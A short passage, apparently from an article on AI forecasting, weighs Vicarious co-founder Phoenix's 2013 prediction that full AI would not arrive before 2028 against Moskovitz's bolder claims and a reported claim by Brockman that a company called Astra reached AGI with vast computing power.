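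Phoenix also told Scientific American in 2013 that Vicarious did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028. He was more modest than Moskovitz, who talked of "the first truly intelligent machines," and honest about how much work remained. If Brockman is right about Astra, another company achieved AGI before Phoenix's date, using more than 100,000 graphics chips instead of "relatively minuscule amounts" of computing power. But Phoenix had given only the earliest date at which Vicarious might succeed, so taking decades longer would not have contradicted his forecast.
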